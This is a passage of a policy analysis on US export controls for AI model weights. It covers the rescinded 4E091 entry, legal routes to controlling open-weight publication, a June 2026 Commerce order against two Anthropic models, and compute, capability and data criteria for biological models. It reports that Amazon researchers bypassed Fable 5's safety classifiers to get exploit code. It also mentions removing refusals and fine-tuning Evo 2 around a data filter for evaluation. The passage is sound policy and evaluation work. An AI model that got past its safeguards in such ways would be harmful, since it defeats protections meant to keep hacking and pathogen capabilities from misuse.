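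According to a decision by the GAO, the audit office of Congress, 4E091 had taken effect on January 13, 2025. It stayed in the regulations until BIS deleted it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog about the June 2026 order against Anthropic, it is doubtful that Commerce could have put the company's models on the control list, because BIS had rescinded the rule behind 4E091 in May 2025. BIS had only announced the rescission at that point, but this probably made little practical difference. Commerce would have struggled to justify enforcing the entry against one company after telling everyone to ignore it.

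The repeal did not reduce the government's underlying powers. ECRA and the EAR remained in place, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) observes, and Commerce relied on them for the June order. The history also shows how fast BIS can work. BIS put the Diffusion Rule into force two days before the official text appeared in the Federal Register, but only after about a year of study with other agencies. It then took eighteen months to repeal the rule, which it did not intend to enforce.

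### The same model, shared in three ways

Suppose a US company has trained a general language model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the model is very good at troubleshooting work with viruses.

The company first keeps the model closed, and customers in France and India query it on servers in the United States. BIS has long held that foreign use of hosted software is not an export, so long as users can't download the software or receive its code, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The June 2026 order took a different view of two models, but it applied to one company. The model's answers could still be a problem if they contained controlled, non-public information about a listed pathogen. Giving a foreign engineer at the company's own office access to the weights is a deemed export, though for EAR99 technology it needs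 no license for most nationalities.

Next the company sends the weights to research partners abroad, which is an ordinary export. Under the rules of December 2026 the file is probably EAR99, so the company can send it to a partner in Germany or Brazil without a license after checking who the partner is and what it plans to do with the weights. Under 4E091, the German partner could have received the weights under the license exception if it met the security requirements. To send them to the Brazilian partner, the company would have had to apply for a license and expect a refusal.

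Finally, the company posts the weights on a public website. Wiley notes that making software available for download abroad normally counts as an export, but the EAR no longer apply to these weights because they are published. The company needs no license, and would not have needed one under 4E091 either. It can now send the file to the Brazilian partner, because the partner could download it anyway. Private technical advice on how to retrain the model would still be subject to the EAR.

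Under the Diffusion Rule, the company would have needed permission to share the model privately with one laboratory in Brazil, but not to publish it for anyone to download. BIS's reasons for not controlling open models were reasonable at the time. But a company that wanted to avoid the paperwork had an incentive to publish, and the rule would not have restricted a dangerous open model.

### Legal routes to a control on publication

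A control on open weights must either bring published weights back under the EAR or rely on a power that does not depend on the EAR, and it must also require people to get permission before uploading them. Most of the available routes meet only one of these two requirements. The speeds below are rough estimates and assume that the agencies already agree on what they want.

| Route | Likely speed | Effect on an open release |
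|---|---|---|
| Amend the definition of "published" | Weeks to months | Brings the chosen weights back under the EAR |
| Add a capability-based entry to the control list | Months or longer | None while the publication exclusion applies |
| Use a temporary 0Y521 classification | Weeks to months | None while the publication exclusion applies |
| Use the emerging-technology power (50 U.S.C. 4817) | Days by letter, many months by full rule | Doubtful while the publication exclusion applies |
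| Apply the limits on US persons' support for weapons programs (section 744.6) | Already in force; days for a specific notice | Possible, but only by stretching the rule |
| Use emergency economic powers | Days to weeks | Doubtful because of the exemption for information |
| Pass a new statute | A year or more | Whatever Congress chooses, within the Constitution |

BIS could amend section 734.7, which defines "published", so that export rules still apply to certain model weights after publication, as it did for gun files. This change alone would leave the weights in EAR99, where licenses are needed only for embargoed countries, listed organizations and weapons uses. Even that might block a public release, because people in embargoed countries could download the weights, but this would be a side effect. A deliberate control would also add a license requirement for those weights. The amendment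 would be vulnerable to legal challenge because it would require people to get the government's permission before publishing.

A **capability-based entry** would be a successor to 4E091 that described what a model can do instead of how much computing power it took to train. It could, for instance, cover biological models that pass a set score on a test of work with dangerous pathogens. However, exporters need criteria they can check. A camera maker can measure a sensor's resolution and get the same answer as BIS, but a model's score depends on how the tester phrases the questions, which tools the model can use and whether someone has retrained it first. The entry would still be useful for closed models because it would cover private transfers of their weights.

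The 0Y521 series is a temporary classification for items that BIS wants to control before it has worked out a permanent entry. The "Y" stands for the letter of the product group, so software is classified as 0D521 and technology as 0E521. To use the series, BIS needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, and must find either that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy reasons justify controlling it. The classification lasts a year unless BIS extends it. In January 2020, BIS used it for software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images.

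A one-year classification is a good fit for a model whose abilities have surprised the government, and BIS could combine it with an amendment to section 734.7 in a single rule. That combination is probably the fastest way to control publication through ordinary export law. Officials would also have to review the decision because the classification would soon expire. But a one-year control suits machines better than weights, because a single lapse would allow the weights to be released permanently.

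Section 4817 of ECRA requires the government to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security and to control their export. Unlike most of ECRA, it requires public comment on each identification, but it also mentions interim controls, such as telling a particular person that an export needs a license. Commerce cited subsection (b)(1) as one of two grounds for its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

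Before identifying a technology, officials must consider its development in foreign countries, the effect of a control on its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would fail the last test, and that this explains why agencies have imposed so few. The argument is strong for open models, because Chinese companies publish several of the best, but weaker for a specialized biological model with no foreign equivalent. Opponents of a control could base objections on these factors, although the factors don't forbid one and courts usually defer to the government on such judgments.

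**Limits on US persons.** Section 744.6 restricts people and companies rather than items, so it can apply even to material outside the EAR. Without a license, a US person may not provide a service they know "may assist or benefit" the design or production of biological weapons anywhere in the world. If a company published weights because a particular weapons program had asked for them, the publication exclusion would not protect it.

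The rule's knowledge requirement makes it hard to apply to published models. A company that publishes a general model for millions of users may be fairly sure that somebody will try to misuse it, but this is very different from knowing that it is helping a weapons program. BIS can also notify a company that a specific activity needs a license because it could involve such support, and in 2022 it issued a general notice of this kind about certain work on advanced chips in China. A similar notice about publishing a named model would be the most direct way around the exclusion, but it would extend the rule well beyond its purpose, which is to cover people who help particular programs.

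A broad reading could also hurt people trying to prevent misuse. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that safety researchers already have reason to wonder whether they break this rule when they test a model by getting it to describe steps toward a weapon. They think such tests should not count as violations, and want BIS to confirm this.

**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis of most US sanctions. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the act allows the government to block a wide range of dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Using it to restrict published weights would be quick and would not depend on the EAR's definitions. But Congress has exempted the export of "information or informational materials" in any format. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this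 exemption to stop the first Trump administration from restricting the video app TikTok.

Model weights could fall on either side of that line. They are files of numbers that people publish, study and exchange much like scientific data, but they are also a working component of software, and few people read them for what they express. The exemption has exceptions for some exports that the government controls for security reasons, but these exceptions refer to sections of an older export law that Congress has largely repealed.

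The exemption also matters for the other routes, because section 4813(b) of ECRA generally prevents the government from using that act to control an item that IEEPA's exemptions protect. If a court decided that published weights were informational materials, an amended section 734.7 could fail even without a constitutional ruling. BIS chose the wording of the exclusion, but part of the protection may come from Congress. Proposals to amend the definition tend to present the exclusion as BIS's own choice.

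Congress could remove that doubt with a new statute. In 2024 a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act (ENFORCE Act), which would have given BIS express authority over exports of "covered AI systems", according to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*. A House committee approved the bill, but it did not become law.

Express authority would make it harder to argue that ECRA was never meant for AI models. It would not change the definition of "published", so Congress or BIS would still have to specify, in the statute or a later rule, how the controls apply to published weights. Congress could also add protections that BIS has little reason to adopt on its own, such as a deadline for decisions or a right of appeal. But legislation takes time, and open models now match closed ones within months. A bill introduced after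 a dangerous ability appeared in a closed model would probably pass too late to affect the first open model with that ability.

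## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

The United States has used an export control against frontier AI models once. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two closed-weight models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. It lifted the restriction after eighteen days. Officials were worried about hacking rather than biology, but the case is also relevant to open-weight models because Commerce had to act without a procedure designed for such cases.

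### Letters to one company

Commerce used an is-informed letter, a private notice in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a license for certain items, customers or uses. The requirement applies when the company receives the letter. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter, invite comments or write a general rule, and the letter doesn't bind competitors that sell the same thing.

Before 2026, BIS used these letters mostly for chips and chipmaking equipment. In August 2022, for example, it told Nvidia that it needed a license to send its A100 and H100 chips to China, and in October it published industry-wide rules. Public restrictions often follow the letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters suit chips well because a chipmaker knows its customers and can comply by canceling an order.

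### From the bypass to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5 is for the public and has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms helped Anthropic test these safeguards. None of the testers found a way to unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

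Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. According to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, in the newsletter keepingpacenews, Amazon told senior officials about this on Thursday evening. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. the next day.

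Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before Anthropic could export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered many of Anthropic's engineers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not describe the security problem in detail. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

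The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including American users, whom the order did not restrict. Anthropic left its other models running.

Officials and Anthropic's technical staff then talked almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed restricted, so the more dangerous version came back first, presumably because the government could name its users.

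Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

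### How serious the bypass was

The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In that account, as related in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

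Anthropic replied with tests of other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's least capable models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Officials may have had other reasons for the order. Semafor reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A related report that a China-linked group had obtained access rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Earlier in the year, the administration had also put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after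 the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so some observers suspected that the order was partly a punishment.

Anthropic has better evidence than the government on the narrow question of the Amazon technique. It was testing its own product, but it named the comparison models, so others can repeat the work. The government has published no evaluation. One of the comparison models, Kimi K2.7, comes from Moonshot, the Chinese company that publishes the Kimi K3 weights. Keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did little good if they could get the same exploit elsewhere.

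That doesn't make the order unreasonable on the evening of June 12. Officials had roughly a day to decide whether a technique that unlocked something minor might also unlock something worse. Hoefer points out that a government cannot "un-export" a capability, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Acting on thin evidence is also easier to defend when the action is reversible, and Anthropic could switch these models back on. The restriction becomes harder to defend each day it continues after the technical facts become clear, because users still can't use the models. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

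### The two legal grounds

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The same section requires public notice and consultation among agencies before the government identifies a technology as emerging, and Commerce had done neither in public. Its best defense is that an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait for the full process.

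Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That risk is plausible for a model that is very good at hacking. But Lutnick applied the requirement to every foreign person in every country, including civilians in friendly countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

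Commerce could argue that a narrower order would not have worked, because a Russian intelligence officer could open an account under a Canadian name and Anthropic could not tell the officer from a real Canadian user. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would need a justification like this, and that the justification depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough, which is what the two sides disputed. He also notes that barring foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

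### Whether using a model exports it

Even a well-founded license requirement applies only to exports, and it is doubtful that answering a question from abroad is one. BIS has long held that foreign use of hosted software is not an export, and said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on these opinions since, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions remain on the bureau's website. The House of Representatives seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. There would be little need for the bill if BIS already had that power, and it was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

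The rule on deemed exports doesn't help Commerce much either, since it requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5 users send prompts and get answers, but never see the weights.

One argument for the other side relies on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers can pass on much of what a model can do, access starts to resemble a transfer. But the regulations exclude compiled programs from the deemed export rule, even though a skilled programmer can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them.

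The other argument is that each answer may be an export. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer might count as controlled technology if it gives information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Bloomfield and his co-authors made a similar case for answers about pathogens. This is probably the government's best theory, but it fits the letter poorly because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled items that their answers would help anyone build.

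On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It argued that the order exceeded the powers in ECRA, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which Congress has exempted from emergency economic controls. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The court never ruled on these arguments, so Commerce can try the same theory again, and the next company to receive such a letter will not know whether it is valid.

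### No other agency had to agree

On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. They were more concerned with how Commerce had reached its decision than with the definition of an export. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions. They asked who had tested the models, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, what would persuade Commerce to lift the restriction, and who would decide. In one question, they asked whether publicly available models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all to the same standard.

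S&P Global (2026) reported on a House hearing in July at which Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. BIS does not need the agreement of the departments that review license applications to send an is-informed letter. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call from Amazon and said it followed from the government's own evaluation of the risk. When lawmakers asked whether BIS had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in Commerce.

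The case for leaving the other departments out is speed. BIS needed about a year to study the Diffusion Rule, whereas Lutnick's letter arrived a day after Amazon's warning. A Commerce spokesman told Semafor that the government had worked through its concerns in "just two weeks". Both claims are fair, but the two weeks are less impressive because Anthropic had no published standard to meet and had to find out in negotiations what would satisfy the government. CAISI already tests leading models before release. According to Hoefer, a published rule that connects test results to restrictions is missing.

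Skipping the review would be riskier in biology than in software. CAISI and the companies can reproduce a software exploit in an afternoon, but judging whether a model's advice on a virus would work takes specialists, many of them in health agencies that don't normally review export licenses. A single department acting overnight could easily overestimate or underestimate the danger.

Kessler expects more rules on the release of frontier models. Representative Ami Bera asked him what would make the next company come forward in the meantime. Kessler told the committee that companies know BIS can restrict who receives their models if they ignore the voluntary review set up by the president's executive order of June 2. A developer may find it hard to treat the review as voluntary when the alternative is a letter like the one Anthropic received. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released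 GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

### Customers abroad

The shutdown also affected foreign governments and companies that had started to depend on the models. European officials told Washington they were frustrated at having to rely on its decisions, according to Semafor. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the order gave such customers a reason to look for models nobody can switch off, which in practice often means Chinese open-weight models. Their main example is GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 13 with a promise of borderless access.

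They describe Z.ai's release of a new model as a response to the order. Z.ai can hardly have prepared the model overnight, although it may well have adjusted its marketing. The broader argument is more convincing, since a hospital in Spain now has a concrete reason to keep a copy of a model on its own machines. It is too early to tell how many customers have switched for this reason.

### If Fable 5 had been open-weight

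Fable 5 had been public for three days when the letter arrived. Anthropic could comply within hours because users had access to the model but the weights stayed on servers the company controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, people in many countries would have had copies by June 12, and the company could not have withdrawn them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. Developers could not carry out such an order on copies running on other people's computers either.

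The letter also would not have applied to the published file, because Section 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. An is-informed letter about an open-weight model therefore has to reach the developer before the upload.

Some of the objections to the June order would then be weaker. Weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, as Rozenshtein says, and a person who downloads them receives a complete copy, so the BIS opinions on remote access would not apply. A worldwide restriction would also be easier to justify, because anyone can use a public download page, including Chinese or Russian military intelligence. The developer would instead argue that it was about to publish, that the regulations permit publication, and that the government may not require permission to speak. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos,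 But Major Questions Remain*, observes that open models escaped the earlier control on weights because nobody can practically contain them after publication. This is a good reason not to chase published copies, but a weaker reason for doing nothing before publication.

An open-weight developer also could not use the fix that ended the June dispute. Anthropic put a better classifier between the users and the model, but an open-weight developer has nowhere to put one. To bring the model back in stages, starting with a hundred approved organizations, the developer would have to withhold the weights from everyone else and forbid those organizations to pass them on, and the model would then no longer be open.

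The timing of the evidence is a bigger problem. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Amazon still found a way past them within days. With an open model, such a discovery comes too late to act on. Testers of an open model don't need to look for clever bypasses, though, because users can remove the safeguards by retraining. Testers can start with what the model can do without safeguards. This is a simpler test, but officials can run it only if they know a release is coming and can get the model in time.

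A mistaken letter sent before a release would do less immediate damage, because no customers would depend on the model yet, but it might stay in force longer with fewer people to challenge it. Anthropic had a large base of users, dozens of prominent supporters in the security industry, a customer willing to sue, and four members of Congress asking questions within a week. A university group told privately to hold back a biological model might have none of these.

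## Which models a control would cover

Lutnick's letter restricted two models by name. A general control on open weights would have to describe models that do not exist yet, in terms that a developer can check before publishing. It could describe them by their size, abilities or training data.

### Training compute and parameter counts

Size is the easiest of these criteria to check. A rule can set a threshold for a model's parameter count or for its training compute, the number of operations used to train it. Regulators were increasingly choosing compute, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). With either measure, a developer knows early whether the rule will apply, and nobody has to test the model or agree on what counts as dangerous. A high threshold also exempts most universities and small firms.

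President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered models based on both their capabilities and their training compute. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, a wide range of uses and strong performance on tasks that pose a serious security risk. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the models were trained on "primarily biological sequence data". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

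Parameter count soon looked like a poor way to identify capable models. Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, could design DNA, RNA and proteins, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that its 7 billion parameters put it below the order's minimum size. Among chatbots, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was large enough to meet the definition, while Meta's Llama 3 8B, released after the order with 8 billion parameters, was too small. Yet Llama 3 8B outperforms the larger model on a number of benchmarks, according to NTIA's *Recommendations*.

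Compute also takes the amount of data into account, but it misses Evo too. Evo's developers trained it on 315 billion letters of DNA, according to *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, so the rule of thumb that put Evo 2 at about 2 × 10^24 operations gives

**6 × 7 billion × 315 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 operations**

That is about an eighth of the order's lower threshold. Evo 2 would have been at roughly 20 times that threshold. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one biological model above the threshold, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap.

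Training compute is a poor guide to what a biological tool can do. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) compares AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, with RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. Training AlphaFold 3 took 1.38 × 10^23 operations, about 650 times as many as RFdiffusion. Designing new proteins could well be the more hazardous ability, but only AlphaFold 3 was above the threshold. Training can also be cheap. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimates that RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-structure tool, cost about $10,000 to train.

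The choice of training data seems to matter more than model size. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 66 genome models on tasks involving viruses in *ViroBench*. A small model trained on varied data did 67.5% better than the much larger original model.

Lowering the threshold enough to include RFdiffusion would also bring in many harmless tools. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most are small, and nearly half are for engineering proteins or designing small molecules such as drugs.

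The word "primarily" left another gap. Epoch AI noted that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could take in all of the roughly 7 billion protein sequences in public databases while its training data remained mostly text. Such a model would have been below the general threshold and exempt from the biological one. The EU has a similar problem. According to Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now*, the EU's guidelines on general-purpose AI seem to leave out biological models, regardless of how much compute they use, because the guidelines require a model to generate language or to turn text into images or video.

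Strong general models can also fall below a compute threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-5, below the 10^26 threshold in both the 2023 order and 4E091. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), developers can also fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones or use more compute when the model answers. Current thresholds don't count the compute used for answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies don't always track exactly how much compute they used, so even the basic figure may be uncertain.

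*The Closing Window* (2026) observes that a training threshold works only if the models below it stay harmless. There is little reason to expect biological tools below the threshold to stay harmless.

### Two risks and the tests that could stand for them

A capability definition avoids these problems by describing what a model can do. In its March 2024 comment to NTIA, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security named two biological risks that policy should address first:

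1. **Reintroduction:** an AI system makes it substantially faster or easier to bring back viruses that could start a pandemic and are now extinct or exist only in laboratories and virus collections.
2. **Enhancement:** an AI system substantially helps people create new or enhanced biological agents that could start a pandemic.

This narrow list leaves out ricin and anthrax, which could kill many people but don't spread from person to person. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) defends the priority on the grounds that harm from such agents is self-limiting, unlike a pandemic. It also advises against defining dangerous models by a list of pathogens. A list works well for shipments of live organisms, but a model could help someone alter a virus that no list includes.

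For reintroduction, the test could measure how well a model helps with laboratory work. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) matches AI abilities to obstacles that the US National Academies identified in 2018. For re-creating known viruses, it cites language models that help people troubleshoot laboratory procedures. The Virology Capabilities Test measures something close to this, so a rule could cover any model that scores higher than virologists.

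Choosing the threshold score is difficult. A threshold at the experts' level on the related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test would cover all 13 open models that Reflection AI compared. However, beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial got little benefit from models that also did very well on written tests.

A laboratory trial is a more direct measure, but it takes months. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues suggest a safe substitute in *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 *Science* article on governing biological models. Evaluators could check whether AI-run robots can make a harmless pathogen without human help, and set the threshold as a percentage of steps that AI has fully automated. This would test automation well, but it would not show how much a model helps a person doing the work by hand.

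Enhancement needs other tests, because many of the relevant models process sequences rather than answer questions. Evaluators can compare a model's predictions about the effects of viral mutations with laboratory measurements. Wei and colleagues did this with 16 existing datasets on human viruses. A rule could cover any model that predicts these effects clearly better than public tools do.

### What a test score can miss

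These scores are proxies for abilities that evaluators can't safely measure. Testing directly whether a model can design a pandemic virus would require making the virus. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which use harmless biology to estimate a dangerous ability, according to Pannu and colleagues.

A proxy can overstate or understate a model's capability. Ye and colleagues found that a genome model's statistical performance on viral sequences poorly predicted whether the sequences it generated would be biologically functional. Performance also dropped sharply on groups of viruses missing from the training data and on viruses discovered later. A model could therefore score high or low depending on which viruses the evaluators held out.

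Critics think it is too early to decide which models a control would cover. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of AI and biological risk were often speculative or weak in method, and argued that accounts of the threat should specify which kinds of model they concern. Rivera prefers capability thresholds to compute thresholds but says experts have little shared understanding of how someone would misuse a design tool. The evidence on chatbots has improved a lot since 2024, but the objection still seems right for design tools, because an official who set a threshold for them today would have little to base it on.

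Refusals can also hide a model's ability, so evaluators of an open model should remove them before testing it. Design tools don't refuse, but their outputs can also understate what they have learned. Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2's internal calculations contained useful information about viral mutations even though its ordinary predictions about them were poor. Testing only the predictions would have understated the risk.

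Users can also improve a model after its release. Less than a month after Evo came out, other scientists had fine-tuned it on data about a family of harmless viruses that infect humans, a kind of data its developers had left out. The 2023 order covered such cases by including models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks. That wording is sensible but vague. With enough money and data, someone could make almost any model dangerous, so a usable rule would have to state how much modification evaluators should try.

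One option is to set a fine-tuning budget, such as 1% of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than that, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The budget would also need to cover data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that pre-release evaluations should account for what a model might gain from additional biological data, including private datasets that outsiders can't inspect.

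*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that some risks arise only when people combine models. A general model can choose a biological tool, run it and explain the results to a user who could not have operated it alone, yet the model and the tool might each pass when tested separately. Evaluators could reduce this problem by giving the general model access to the best public tools during testing, although new tools would keep appearing after its release.

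### Marginal risk as a legal test

Even a model with a worrying ability may add little to what people can already download. NTIA therefore proposed that the government consider restrictions only when the marginal risks of open weights substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. In principle, the risk side of that comparison is

**marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are public − expected harm if they are not**

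Nobody can measure either term, so an agency would compare the model's test scores with those of public models and ask experts how much the difference matters. GovAI made this kind of judgment about a copy of Evo 2 that it had fine-tuned in an experiment to get around the data filter. It considered the risk of misuse probably low because other public biological models already performed better.

A legal test based on marginal risk would protect developers from pointless restrictions and require the government to explain what a control would achieve. For the same reason, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted officials to consider whether similar models were available from sources that the United States and its partners could not control. The test would also leave many existing biological tools uncontrolled, because most of the tools that one survey classed as potentially dangerous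 were already fully open.

The weakness is that the comparison changes with every release. Suppose a rule covers any model that scores at least 10 points above the best public model, which scores 50. Developers then publish models that score 58, 66 and 74, in that order. The rule covers none of them, because each scores only 8 points above the last, but the best public score has risen by 24 points.

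A fixed limit of 60 would have stopped the model that scored 66 if its developer was subject to US law. If a company in Beijing had published that model, the fixed limit would have kept restricting American models that were no better. The limit in 4E091 moved automatically with the best published model, so it had the first of these problems.

A compromise would be to fix the comparison for a set period, perhaps a year, and require officials to justify any change. They could then account for a foreign release without letting a series of small changes go unexamined. A year may be too long, since open models follow closed ones so quickly.

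### Definitions based on training data

For biological design tools, training data may be a better basis for a control than model size, and it is easier to check than ability. When the developers of the protein model ESM3 left out viral proteins, the model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2's developers got a similar result by leaving out viral genomes. A rule based on training data could apply to small models, and a laboratory that never used the listed data would immediately know it was not covered.

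Bloomfield and colleagues combined data with compute in their 2024 article. They would begin with two classes of model:

- models trained with very large computing resources, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large amounts of biological sequence or structure data
- models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread

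Regulators could adjust the definition as the technology changed. The article called for mandatory evaluation of these models before release, with restrictions only if the results justified them.

The compute figure looks too high for specialized tools. The largest training runs for biology in Epoch AI's 2026 database used about 10^24 operations, far below that figure. Evo 2 would have been outside both classes, because its developers used public data and less compute than the figure. The class for sensitive data is more useful, since it would cover a small model trained on unpublished experiments.

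*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) divides biological data into five levels according to what a model could learn from it. Level 0, the vast majority of data, would have no restrictions. Level 1 covers general information about viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, such as their genome sequences. Level 2 covers traits such as the range of species a virus can infect, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals. Level 3 covers data on how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment, and Level 4 covers variants in which those traits are stronger than in nature. The paper proposes these levels for controlling access to new data, but an export rule could use them to cover, for instance, any model trained on data from Levels 3 and 4.

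This would work only if dangerous abilities depend on the listed data. The authors acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, and that the levels they propose would need revision if models can learn enough from such data. The definitions of these levels also need better wording, because they use the phrase "reasonably anticipated", and the authors criticize older research rules for asking scientists to judge exactly that. They want a board of experts to turn the definitions into objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities.

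Officials would also struggle to check compliance with a data rule, because a weights file does not list the data used to train the model. Developers share the training data for only 46% of the models in Epoch AI's database. The rule would have to require developers to keep records, and officials would mostly have to trust that the records are accurate.

### Three models under three rules

A worked example shows where each kind of rule fails. The compute rule uses the 2023 order's thresholds and counts the compute used to train both a model and any model it builds on. The capability rule covers a model that passes a set score on a test for reintroduction or enhancement after evaluators have removed its refusals and fine-tuned it. The data rule covers a model trained on restricted datasets from Levels 3 and 4.

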